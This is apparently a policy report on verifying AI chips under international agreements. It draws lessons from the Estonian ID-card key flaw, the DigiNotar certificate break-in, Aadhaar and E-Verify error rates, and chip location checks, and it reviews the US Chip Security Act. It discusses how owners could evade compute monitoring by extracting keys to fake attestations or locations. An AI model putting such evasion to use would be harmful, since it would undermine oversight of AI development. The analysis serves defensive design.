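The researchers, based in the Czech Republic, told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017. Estonia didn't learn of it until 30 August, from the researchers themselves. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with 41 experts close to the case, traces what happened in between. Austria had sent other European governments a notice about faulty chips, but it was so general that Estonia and several other countries missed its relevance. In June, Infineon's representative in Estonia denied that the Austrian problem had anything to do with Estonian cards. Estonia received an official notice on 31 August from Gemalto, which made the cards with Infineon's chips. Gemalto maintains that it had passed on the information in time, but the Estonian authorities dispute this.

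The researchers planned to publish on 30 October, so the authorities had two months. They released a software update on 25 October and began renewing cards in large numbers on 31 October, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, more than half of those in the country. Holders could still travel on a suspended card, but they couldn't log in or sign with it until they renewed its certificates at home or at a police service point.

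By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, which the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) puts at 95% of the affected cards in electronic use. The state then permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used electronically for a year. The Authority's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018) reports that, shortly before the deadline, holders had completed 339,000 of 471,000 renewals (72%) remotely.

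The authority knows of no case in which anyone exploited the flaw. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a signature made with a recovered key would look exactly like a genuine one. The state also took a real risk by leaving the cards working for 65 days after the warning and issuing flawed cards as late as 25 October.

#### Why Estonia could recover

Estonia's authorities couldn't make better keys elsewhere and load them onto the cards, because the law on binding signatures required each card to generate its own private key and never release it. The chip also couldn't generate the longer RSA keys that might have resisted the attack. Luckily, it did support elliptic curve cryptography, a signing method that the flaw didn't affect, and the update switched the cards to it. Cybernetica estimates that making and distributing new cards would have taken at least a year.

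Estonia also benefited from earlier decisions. The state already had a system for updating cards over the internet, which it had used to correct badly coded certificates. The country's phone-based identity scheme had moved to elliptic curves some years earlier, so much of the surrounding software could handle them. Estonian law also let the police suspend certificates, which could be undone, whereas other countries revoked theirs. Because Estonian digital signatures carry a timestamp, people could show that they had signed older documents before the flaw became known, and those documents stayed valid.

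The renewal itself went less smoothly. The update system couldn't handle so many cards at once, and the authorities had launched it without proper testing. Another 18,000 cards were too old to update remotely, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*. Valtna-Dvořák found that people who hardly ever used their cards electronically crowded the police service points and kept out people who needed theirs for work. Officials had little idea who the heavy users were. In an exercise earlier that year, they had asked public bodies how much they depended on the card, and only one had reported even a mild dependency. When officials asked again during the crisis, this time about revoking every card, they learned that everyone depended on it.

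#### Keys made outside the card

A second flaw was discovered because Estonia publishes the cards' certificates. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, searched them and found that some cards issued to different people contained the same private key, so the holders could impersonate each other. This could happen only if the manufacturer had generated keys outside the chip and copied them in, which the security rules forbade. In another case, a manufacturing error had corrupted a public key so badly that Parsovs could recover the private key.

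The authority didn't accept Parsovs's warning without confirmation, which took nearly 18 months, according to the newspaper Postimees. The police later demanded €152 million from Gemalto, as ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* reports.

No attestation could have exposed this, because a copied key produces signatures as valid as the original's. Attestations from AI chips would likewise not show an inspector whether the manufacturer had kept copies of the chips' keys. Publishing the public keys would at least let outsiders look for duplicates and signs of weak key generation, as Parsovs did. It would also reveal roughly how many chips exist, which manufacturers and governments may prefer to keep secret.

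### The break-in at DigiNotar

The Estonian flaws were in the keys of individual cards, while in the Dutch case an intruder gained use of the keys that sign other people's certificates.

A certificate authority signs certificates stating which public key belongs to which website, much as a chip maker does for its chips. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of accepted authorities, and any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site. DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, was on that list. It also issued certificates for Dutch government services, including DigiD, which people use to log in to the tax office and other agencies.

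*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack on DigiNotar. The intruder got into its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to use keys without releasing them. The intruder didn't need to extract the keys, because anyone who controlled the servers could send the module certificates to sign, as long as a member of staff had activated the key with a smartcard. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had activated keys, but some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, so at least some keys must have been active.

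DigiNotar noticed rogue certificates on 19 July, when a repaired routine test showed that the certificates issued didn't match the office's records. It revoked those it could find, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It didn't tell the government. It had also missed a certificate covering Google's sites, which somebody then used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A Gmail user exposed the attack on 28 August by asking on a support forum about a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because the rogue certificate failed an extra check that the browser made on certificates for Google's own sites.

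Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more. The intruder had full control of all eight certificate servers, where DigiNotar also kept its logs, and somebody had tampered with the records. The intruder might have made certificates that matched genuine ones in everything except the key. Since nobody could reliably separate genuine certificates from rogue ones, the only safe course was to reject all of them. Certificate Transparency, a later system of public logs, lets outsiders see certificates that an authority's own records may omit.

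#### Replacing the government's certificates

The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September and began running the company's systems, but it did not revoke its own DigiNotar certificates that day. The technology magazine CIO reported that DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, and the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, warned that withdrawing them at once would disrupt or block automatic communication between computers. The vehicle registration authority, for example, quickly found another supplier for its website, but the police, insurers and every other organisation that exchanged data with it had to change certificates at the same moment, or the links would fail.

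Microsoft was about to release an update blocking all DigiNotar certificates on Windows computers worldwide. At the Dutch government's request, it delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*), although Dutch customers could install it by hand. Many Dutch computers therefore lacked this protection that week, even though the Netherlands was at the centre of the crisis.

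DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. Its government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of the others not until 1 November. Even then, an exception covered certificates used in dealings with the tax administration, which had added other safeguards and accepted the remaining risk.

An official review, *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, found that before the break-in all the government bodies involved had relied on an accredited auditor to oversee the certificate system. The government lacked a good overview of how many certificates were in circulation and of what kinds. Replacing all of them took months, according to the Dutch magazine Computable.

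### What AI chips support today

AI chips already have some of the features that verification needs. Nvidia's data-centre chips offer Confidential Computing, which Scher and Thiergart suggest two countries could use to evaluate a model jointly. Both countries would approve the evaluation code, and the hardware would run only that code and keep each side's secrets from the other. Both reviews conclude that the features now on sale fall well short of what an agreement between rivals would require.

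| Mechanism | What it would add | How ready reviewers judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | A signed record of the software loaded, and protected memory | Some versions already common; Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state |
| Attestation of the workload | Evidence of which program, model and data a chip used | Unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues |
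| Signed location reports | A rough position for each chip, without a visit | New chips or an added processor, probably with better protection of keys |
| FlexHEG, added to existing chips | A separate secure processor that checks what a chip does | Under two years to design and test one version, in Scher and Thiergart's estimate of November 2024 |
| FlexHEG, strongest versions | The same, with better protection against tampering and evasion | New hardware around the chip, according to Baker and colleagues in July 2025 |
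| Limits on data links between groups of chips | A physical obstacle to large training runs | Minor changes to existing technology, plus access to the site |

A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) processor would sit beside an AI chip and monitor its work as it runs, whereas an ordinary attestation records what the chip loaded at the start. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the workload the owner declared, or control which other chips the chip can exchange data with. A surrounding enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

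Because the processor is separate, rival states could vet it together without trusting everything inside an Nvidia chip. It could also work with chips already in use. Interpreting the data it collects is the hard part. Baker and colleagues, who treat FlexHEGs as a kind of network tap, say it is still unsolved how an inspector could use the data passing between chips to verify that a cluster ran the declared workload and nothing else. Some of that analysis would have to run on a jointly guarded cluster. They add that the taps still need to be designed, or suitable existing ones found.

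The limits on data links need no signing key. In one version, technicians would connect 128 chips to each other at full speed but give the group only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text a model receives and sends, but not the far larger exchanges with other groups that a big training run requires. An inspector would need to visit and monitor the site, but wouldn't need to see any code.

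#### When the owner has the hardware

Researchers with physical access to up-to-date servers have extracted attestation keys from them. The makers' guarantees do not cover attackers with physical access. This exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents cloud servers and mainly fears network intruders, but it is a serious gap in AI oversight because the party under inspection owns the building and may keep the machines for years.

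Anyone who extracts a chip's key can write a program that signs any measurement in that chip's name. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem for location checks too, since someone could use the key to respond from one place while the chip runs in another. They point out that letting inspectors visit in person, which needs no new technology, can often substitute for mechanisms that aren't ready. For some years, attestation is likely to be more useful as a supplement to visits than as a replacement.

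### Revoking and replacing keys in AI chips

Both governments delayed cutting off keys that they knew to be unsafe, because too much depended on them. An AI agreement could reduce that pressure by using attestations only to inform inspectors, not to decide whether chips may run. Suspending a flawed type of chip would then leave the data centres working, and inspectors would lose one source of evidence until the repair. If chips instead needed a licence to run, the same suspension could shut down AI services across an economy, which would give officials a strong reason to wait, as Donner did.

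Inspectors would still need a way to check compliance during the repair, and the agreement should specify it in advance. Cameras, seals and on-site staff are slow and intrusive, but they could be workable at fifty data centres for a few months. Without such a plan, each newly discovered flaw would give a state that wanted to cheat a good opportunity to do so.

Suspending fewer chips would also help. A manufacturer can use a separate intermediate key for each factory or production batch, so that one compromised key affects thousands of chips rather than millions. DigiNotar's experience suggests that this requires a reliable record of what each key has signed, kept on a machine that an intruder in the signing system can't alter. Without that record, nobody will know how far the damage extends, and the whole range of chips will come under suspicion.

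Some flaws in signing keys would be harder to fix in AI chips than in Estonian identity cards. Estonia could repair its cards because software could bypass the flawed function, but no update can remove a flaw in a key fixed in the silicon or in the permanent code that takes the first measurement. Baker and colleagues accept that states may have to replace insecure chips altogether. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. The chips would be easier to reach than the cards, however, because they are in a limited number of buildings with engineers on hand. A separate device such as a FlexHEG would also probably be much cheaper to replace than the chip it monitors.

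Chip makers can prepare for the milder cases by building in a second signing method and a tested way to switch to it. Cybernetica recommends planning even for algorithms that don't exist yet. But a remote update can also be used to attack the system, because whoever can sign one can replace the code that takes the measurements. Estonians have to trust their own state with this power, while a Chinese data centre would have to accept updates from an American chip maker, or an American inspector would have to accept that China had blocked them. Both sides would therefore have to approve any update, which may take too long in an emergency.

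Renewing a key also requires confirming who should receive the new one. An Estonian whose card had failed could go to a police service point and identify herself by her face, but a chip whose old key is compromised has no comparable second proof of identity. Its owner could use the stolen key to request a new one for a different device. To prevent this, an inspector would have to examine the chip in person, or the maker would have to build in a second, separately protected key for renewal.

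### Dependence on one supplier

Estonia depended on Gemalto for its cards and on a single company, SK Identity Solutions, for the certificates. It did not audit Gemalto's work on the cards until 2017, when the contract was ending. In one of the interviews that Valtna-Dvořák analysed, an official said, "we haven't seen any logs or anything". Several interviewees thought that the suppliers had kept quiet because Estonia was a small customer and because disclosing a flaw before a fix exists is dangerous. The second reason has some merit, but keeping quiet let the supplier decide when a state should learn that its identity system was unsafe.

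European rules didn't fill the gap, because they required governments to report only incidents, and nobody had yet broken a card. An AI agreement should therefore require chip makers to report serious weaknesses to the inspectors on both sides, even without any sign of an attack. The drawback is that each side would learn of flaws it could exploit against the other before a repair was ready.

Having several suppliers does not by itself prevent dependence on one of them. The Dutch government had seven, including DigiNotar, and still needed months to switch because its systems accepted certificates only from particular suppliers and connected organisations had to change together. A second supplier helps in an emergency only if the systems that check signatures already accept its keys and somebody has practised the switch. For AI chips, inspectors' software would need to accept attestations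 from both the chip and a separate monitoring device, so that the check can continue if one fails.

The suppliers must also be independent of each other in the parts and code they use. The Infineon flaw affected Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu, even though the four compete with one another. Two AI chips from rival companies might likewise share a purchased security component or a piece of key-generation code. Inspectors would need a list of such shared parts to know how many separate failures it would take to defeat their checks. Baker and colleagues call for openly published designs for secure boot and tamper protection, which more people could examine. But if every manufacturer adopted the same design, any flaw the examiners missed would affect all of their chips.

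## Checks at the point of use and their error rates

A digital signature is either valid under its public key or not, but many checks at the point of use give less definite results. A fresh fingerprint scan never matches the stored one exactly, and a signal's travel time shows only roughly where a chip is. The operator therefore has to decide how close a result must be to pass.

### How a threshold trades one error for the other

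When a woman puts her finger on the reader at a ration shop, the software compares the scan only with the record under her ID number, which is much easier than searching the whole register for duplicates. It still accepts her only if the similarity score is above a threshold.

Suppose genuine holders score 70 on average and impostors 30, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a threshold of 50, 2.3% of genuine holders fail and 2.3% of impostors pass. At 60, only 0.13% of impostors pass, but 16% of genuine holders fail. At 40, only 0.13% of genuine holders fail, but 16% of impostors pass. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the operator needs better evidence, such as a cleaner scan or a second finger.

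Allowing retries has mostly the same effect as lowering the threshold. If each attempt were independent, three tries at a threshold of 50 would cut false rejections to about one in 85,000 and raise false acceptances to nearly 7%. In practice the attempts aren't independent. A second try helps someone whose finger was wet or badly placed, but a worn fingertip scans poorly every time.

The impostors in this example use their own fingers, which is also how laboratories usually measure false acceptance. Someone with a silicone copy of the right fingerprint would score far higher than 30. A published false acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a prepared attacker would succeed, and most of the attackers that matter in AI oversight will be prepared.

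The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The check at a ration shop ought to be lenient, because a false rejection may leave a household without food for the month, while a false acceptance loses the state a few kilograms of grain. A bank might reasonably be stricter about a large transfer.

### Why Aadhaar's published failure rates disagree

Aadhaar now handles about 100 million checks a day, so each percentage point of failure means about a million failed checks a day. Published failure rates range from 2.5% to 49%, largely because they measure different things.

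The lowest rate comes from the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh, where people who collect subsidised grain have to pass a fingerprint check. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) examined the records for 1 to 16 December 2017. Shops tried to authenticate 3.77 million ration cards, and 94,030 (2.5%) failed.

The failure rate varied widely between districts. It was 5.2% in YSR Kadapa and 5.1% in Vizianagaram, more than twice the state average. East Godavari had the most failures, 14,307, or 15% of the total. Within districts, the number of failures did not closely follow the number of cards. People's work may wear down their fingers more in some places than in others, but scanners and shopkeepers probably differ too.

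The error messages did not help decide between these explanations, because they classed about 92% of the failures as biometric mismatches without distinguishing a dirty scanner from a worn finger. The other failures had causes such as an invalid Aadhaar number or missing biometric data in the central database. Singh and Chhatre recommend more specific messages and a compulsory test to find each person's most readable finger. India's national auditor later found that the identity authority had no system for analysing why authentications failed.

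A mismatch can also be correct, because someone may have tried to use another person's card. The 2.5% failure rate may therefore include correct rejections as well as false ones. Estimating the false rejection rate would require following up a sample of failures to establish who those people were.

A much higher failure rate emerged in 2018, when India's Supreme Court was deciding whether Aadhaar was constitutional. Ajay Bhushan Pandey, then the authority's chief executive, showed the judges a slide on which the success rate for government services had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*, which cites the news site The Quint. The rate for private services such as banks and telecoms had improved. Pandey also said that the authority counts an authentication as successful if the person gets through after several attempts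 on the same day, so the failure rate for single scans must have been higher than 12%.

In written answers in the same case, the authority gave national failure rates of 6% for fingerprints and 8.54% for irises, this time as shares of the Aadhaar numbers people had tried to authenticate. The finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2016–17 had cited estimated failure rates of 5% for one district of Andhra Pradesh, 37% for Rajasthan and 49% for Jharkhand.

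| Failure rate | What it counts | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Ration cards | Andhra Pradesh, 1–16 December 2017 |
| 6% (fingerprints), 8.54% (irises) | Aadhaar numbers | All India, given to the Supreme Court in 2018 |
| 12% | Authentications for government services, after any same-day retries | All India, given to the Supreme Court in 2018 |
| 5% to 49% | Estimates for individual states and one district | Economic Survey for 2016–17 |

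The 2.5% and the 12% could both be right. A ration card usually covers a household, so if one member's fingerprint fails, another member can often try, or the same person can come back the next day. Suppose that 12% of people fail on a given day even after several tries. If every household then had one more independent chance, only 1.4% of households would fail (0.12 × 0.12), which would more than account for the gap. Andhra Pradesh may also have had better equipment than other states, and the national figure covers more services than grain.

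The operator of a chip check could cause the same confusion without lying. Failure rates counted per signal, per chip and per data centre could differ by a factor of ten on the same day. An agreement on AI should therefore specify the unit, the period and how retries are counted before anybody publishes a rate.

### Who fails repeatedly

People collect grain every month, so a monthly failure rate of 2.5% produces 30 failures a year for every 100 cards. The monthly rate alone doesn't determine how those failures are distributed across cards. If failures were independent from month to month, 26% of cards (1 − 0.975¹²) would fail at least once a year. If the same cards failed every time, only 2.5% of cards would fail, but the households holding them would face a failure every month.

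Singh and Chhatre report that 5,264 cards in Andhra Pradesh failed in both November and December 2017, which is 5.6% of December's failures. If November's failure rate was also about 2.5%, chance alone would have produced about 2,350 repeats. Failures therefore fell on the same households a little over twice as often as chance would predict. But about 94% of the cards that failed in December had not failed the month before.

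This doesn't show how many households were in serious trouble, because very different situations would produce the same count. In one, 45% of cards have a 5.6% chance of failing each month and the others never fail, so 22% of all cards fail at least once a year. In another, about 3,000 cards fail every month and the rest fail at random 2.4% of the time. The second would be much worse, because those 3,000 households would never get through the check. An operator could find these households within a few months by counting consecutive failures on each card, which costs almost nothing.

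Counting by card also hides individual people's failures. A man whose fingerprints never scan doesn't appear in the figures if his daughter collects the grain, but a widow who lives alone has nobody to send. Some people may stop going to the shop after several failures, and the failure rate then no longer includes them.

### E-Verify and GOV.UK Verify

Identity checks can produce errors even when they don't use biometrics. E-Verify, the US government's system for checking whether a new employee may legally work, mainly compares records. An employer enters details such as the worker's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the system compares them with Social Security and immigration files. If they don't match, the worker can contest the result.

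The research firm Westat evaluated E-Verify for the government in 2009, using cases from the previous year, and estimated that 96% of its initial answers were correct. Fewer than 1% of authorised workers initially failed the check. But about 6% of the people checked had no right to work, and E-Verify wrongly confirmed roughly 54% of them, with a plausible range of 37% to 64%. Many of these workers had presented the details of someone who had the right to work, so the records matched.

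A system that approved everyone without checking would have been correct about 94% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure when almost everyone is honest. The operator of a chip check could truthfully report 99% accuracy and still miss most of the diverted chips.

E-Verify also wrongly rejected some groups more often than others. An earlier Westat evaluation, from 2007, found that almost 10% of foreign-born US citizens initially failed the check, compared with 0.1% of US-born citizens. Social Security files often still listed naturalised citizens as foreigners. The government later added naturalisation and passport records to the check. Better evidence of this kind can reduce false rejections without loosening the threshold.

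In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that 2.6% of new hires had failed the initial check in the previous fiscal year. Of all new hires, 0.3% contested the result and won, while 2.3% ended with a final rejection. The initial check therefore wrongly rejected at least 0.3% of new hires. The true rate may be higher, because some people who were entitled to work may not have learned of the failure or had time to contest it.

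GOV.UK Verify, a British system, let people prove their identity online through private companies, which checked documents and sources such as credit records. The government's 2016 business case projected that 90% of people who tried to sign up would succeed. The National Audit Office found in 2019 that only 48% did, and only 38% of those trying to use it to claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. These rates exclude anyone who gave up partway through the application. The government closed the system in 2023.

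Most of these people were presumably who they said they were. Someone with no passport, driving licence or credit history gives a verifier little to check, and the system could not distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence of fraud. Checks on chips have the same weakness, because a chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled or may be behind a firewall.

### Locating a chip by timing its signals

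The leading method of location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight and every device on the route adds a delay. A state with a dedicated radio link could send signals at nearly the speed of light, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

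Even that is good enough for some purposes. If a server in Singapore gets the chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in a Hanoi data centre, because the border is only about 150 kilometres away. The answer would have to arrive within roughly 1.5 milliseconds, and an extra millisecond spent on signing or routing would make the test inconclusive.

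An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. This is timing's main advantage over satellite positioning, where the owner could feed a receiver false signals. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers timing much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. It also recommends combining timing with a central chip registry.

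Retries also work better here than with fingerprints. A chip needs only one fast response to pass, and a slow response may just mean that the network is congested, so the server can send a hundred requests and keep the shortest response time. This reduces false alarms without making it easier for a distant chip to pass, as long as the signing key is secure.

An unsigned briefing, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and describes the method as practical for detecting chips diverted to restricted countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to identify the country a chip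 is in, but not to reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

The timing of a response shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. Someone who extracts the key can answer from Singapore while the chip works in Shenzhen, much as an unauthorised worker passes E-Verify with another person's details. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each processor by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. This would bring back the problem of matching thresholds. The prototype identified processors with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but these are weak evidence of how accurate it would be across millions of processors.

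Like a register of owners and sites, timing can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

### How the alternatives compare

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways to find out where an exported chip is: visits by inspectors, chips mailed in by the owner for inspection, video inspections, the owner's inventory software, and remote location using satellites, the networks the chip connects to, or signal timing. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical visits and signal timing currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on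 security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect for its cost. In every scenario, timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical visits. This is plausible, because another signal costs almost nothing, while another visit requires an inspector, a plane ticket and the host's cooperation. Feldgoise still recommends visits as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

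Ten million runs show that the ranking holds under many combinations of the researchers' assumptions, but not that those assumptions cover everything that could happen, so the result is weaker than the number of runs makes it look. The study also addresses commercial smuggling, where the aim is to find leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling those costs would deter. In an agreement between rival states, a government might have both the laboratories to extract keys and a reason to spend heavily on doing so. Visits would then be worth far more than their price per detected chip suggests.

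### What an alarm would mean

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a regulator checks a million chips, and the check flags 90% of the diverted chips but also 1% of the others. The table shows the results if 2% of the chips have been diverted and if 0.1% have.

| | 2% diverted | 0.1% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 20,000 | 1,000 |
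| Diverted chips flagged | 18,000 | 900 |
| Diverted chips missed | 2,000 | 100 |
| Legitimate chips flagged | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 8% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but a flag is probably right in the first and probably wrong in the second, because the second has fewer violations. The first column is closer to the present, since Epoch AI's estimate implies that smugglers have diverted about 3% of the world's AI computing power to China, while the second is closer to conditions under a successful agreement. As enforcement improves, each flag is less likely to be right, and officials become more tempted to ignore flags altogether.

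A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the regulator repeated the test on every flagged chip in the second column, about 810 diverted chips and 100 legitimate ones would fail again, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But some legitimate chips will fail every time, just as worn fingertips do on a fingerprint scanner. For example, repeated signals will never reach chips in data centres that are cut off from the internet for security. These chips need a different kind of second check, such as a visit.

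False alarms would also come in groups. A single site with 5,000 chips and a faulty connection could account for half of the wrong flags in either column, and one inspector could clear them in one trip. The workload therefore depends on the number of flagged sites, not chips.

Missed chips would also come in groups, which is more worrying. The example assumes each diverted chip has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection. But a smuggler who can extract the key from one chip can probably do the same with the next thousand of the same type, so the real detection rate might be close to 100% for amateurs and close to zero for the best-equipped violators. Similarly, E-Verify caught some unauthorised workers but missed others who used borrowed identities, because their records matched.

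### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have been working on a requirement for such checks since May 2025. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The revision extended the deadline to a year (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

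It also no longer insists on location signals. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a text that the bill's House sponsor offered for the annual defence bill in June, would let the department accept any of several "chip security mechanisms". They include:

- periodic on-site audits at the buyer's approved location;
- periodic statements, from an American-headquartered company or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
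- signal timing through trusted servers.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would have 210 days to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. The requirement would cover exported chips for AI data centres but not chips inside the United States. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

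The text handles failed checks fairly sensibly. The final rule may require companies to tell the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but only after they have had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This delay would remove many false alarms before they reached an inspector. But in the March version the rule "includes" this reporting duty, while in Huizenga's it "may include" it. If the department left the duty out, the government might not learn how often or where the checks fail.

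Rehman, who has no legal background, makes two further criticisms that seem right. The "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could move chips in or out before the inspectors arrived. The department would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, even though such a record could later help verify a treaty.

#### Supporters and opponents

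Supporters mostly argue that imperfect information is better than the current lack of it. A letter from Senator Cotton's office concedes that no tool is foolproof but presents location verification as a modern response to the concealment methods used in past smuggling cases. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* predicts that it will help the department's export-control bureau decide where to send its few investigators. CNAS recommended in June 2025 that chip designers add location verification through software. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that the timing method has already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would bring more sales and faster export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry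 support*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also calls geolocation brittle and untested at scale, and warns that adversaries could evade it.

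The claim of infeasibility has weakened since then. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do what the bill requires, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

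On 30 November Nvidia said it would require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its processors to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to firms that refuse, Voltgrid News notes. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older chips would need another method.

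A stronger objection is that the method is untested. Fleet Intelligence shows that cooperative customers can report their chips' locations in large numbers, just as Aadhaar shows that most cardholders can pass a fingerprint check. It doesn't show how often the check would raise a false alarm across millions of chips, or how many diverted chips it would miss. Nobody has published either rate. A trial could measure false alarms fairly cheaply by checking chips whose locations inspectors had already confirmed. To measure missed chips, a team with money and time would have to try moving a few servers without triggering an alarm.

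#### Where the bill stands

By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

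Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. As of 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the final text, and the negotiators had not released it, so it was still unclear which deadlines and reporting duties had survived.

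## Exclusion, overrides and the speed of introduction

The harm a failed check does depends on what happens next. If a customer's worn fingerprint doesn't scan but the shopkeeper can record the failure and hand over the grain anyway, she loses a few minutes. If he can't, her family may go without food. An error rate alone therefore doesn't show how many people a verification system will exclude.

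The best measurement of exclusion comes from Jharkhand, a state in eastern India that began introducing Aadhaar fingerprint checks at its ration shops in August 2016. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people entitled to subsidised food lost access to it at some point during the reforms. They mainly blame how the state managed the transition. The details are in their 2020 working paper of the same title, revised in 2021.

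### The Jharkhand experiment

Indian ration shops sell poor households up to 5 kilograms of rice and wheat per person a month at 80–90% below the market price. The dealers who run the shops therefore have a strong reason to sell the grain elsewhere. Economists call the difference between what the government ships and what households receive "leakage". An earlier estimate put it at 44% of Jharkhand's grain in 2011–12.

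The state planned to reduce leakage in two phases. In the first, it gave each shop an electronic device. Households had to link at least one member's Aadhaar number to their ration card, and a linked member had to scan a finger at each purchase. Until the second phase, the government shipped each shop its customers' full entitlement every month, regardless of how much the shop had handed out. In the second phase, called reconciliation, it used the devices' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and cut the next delivery by that amount.

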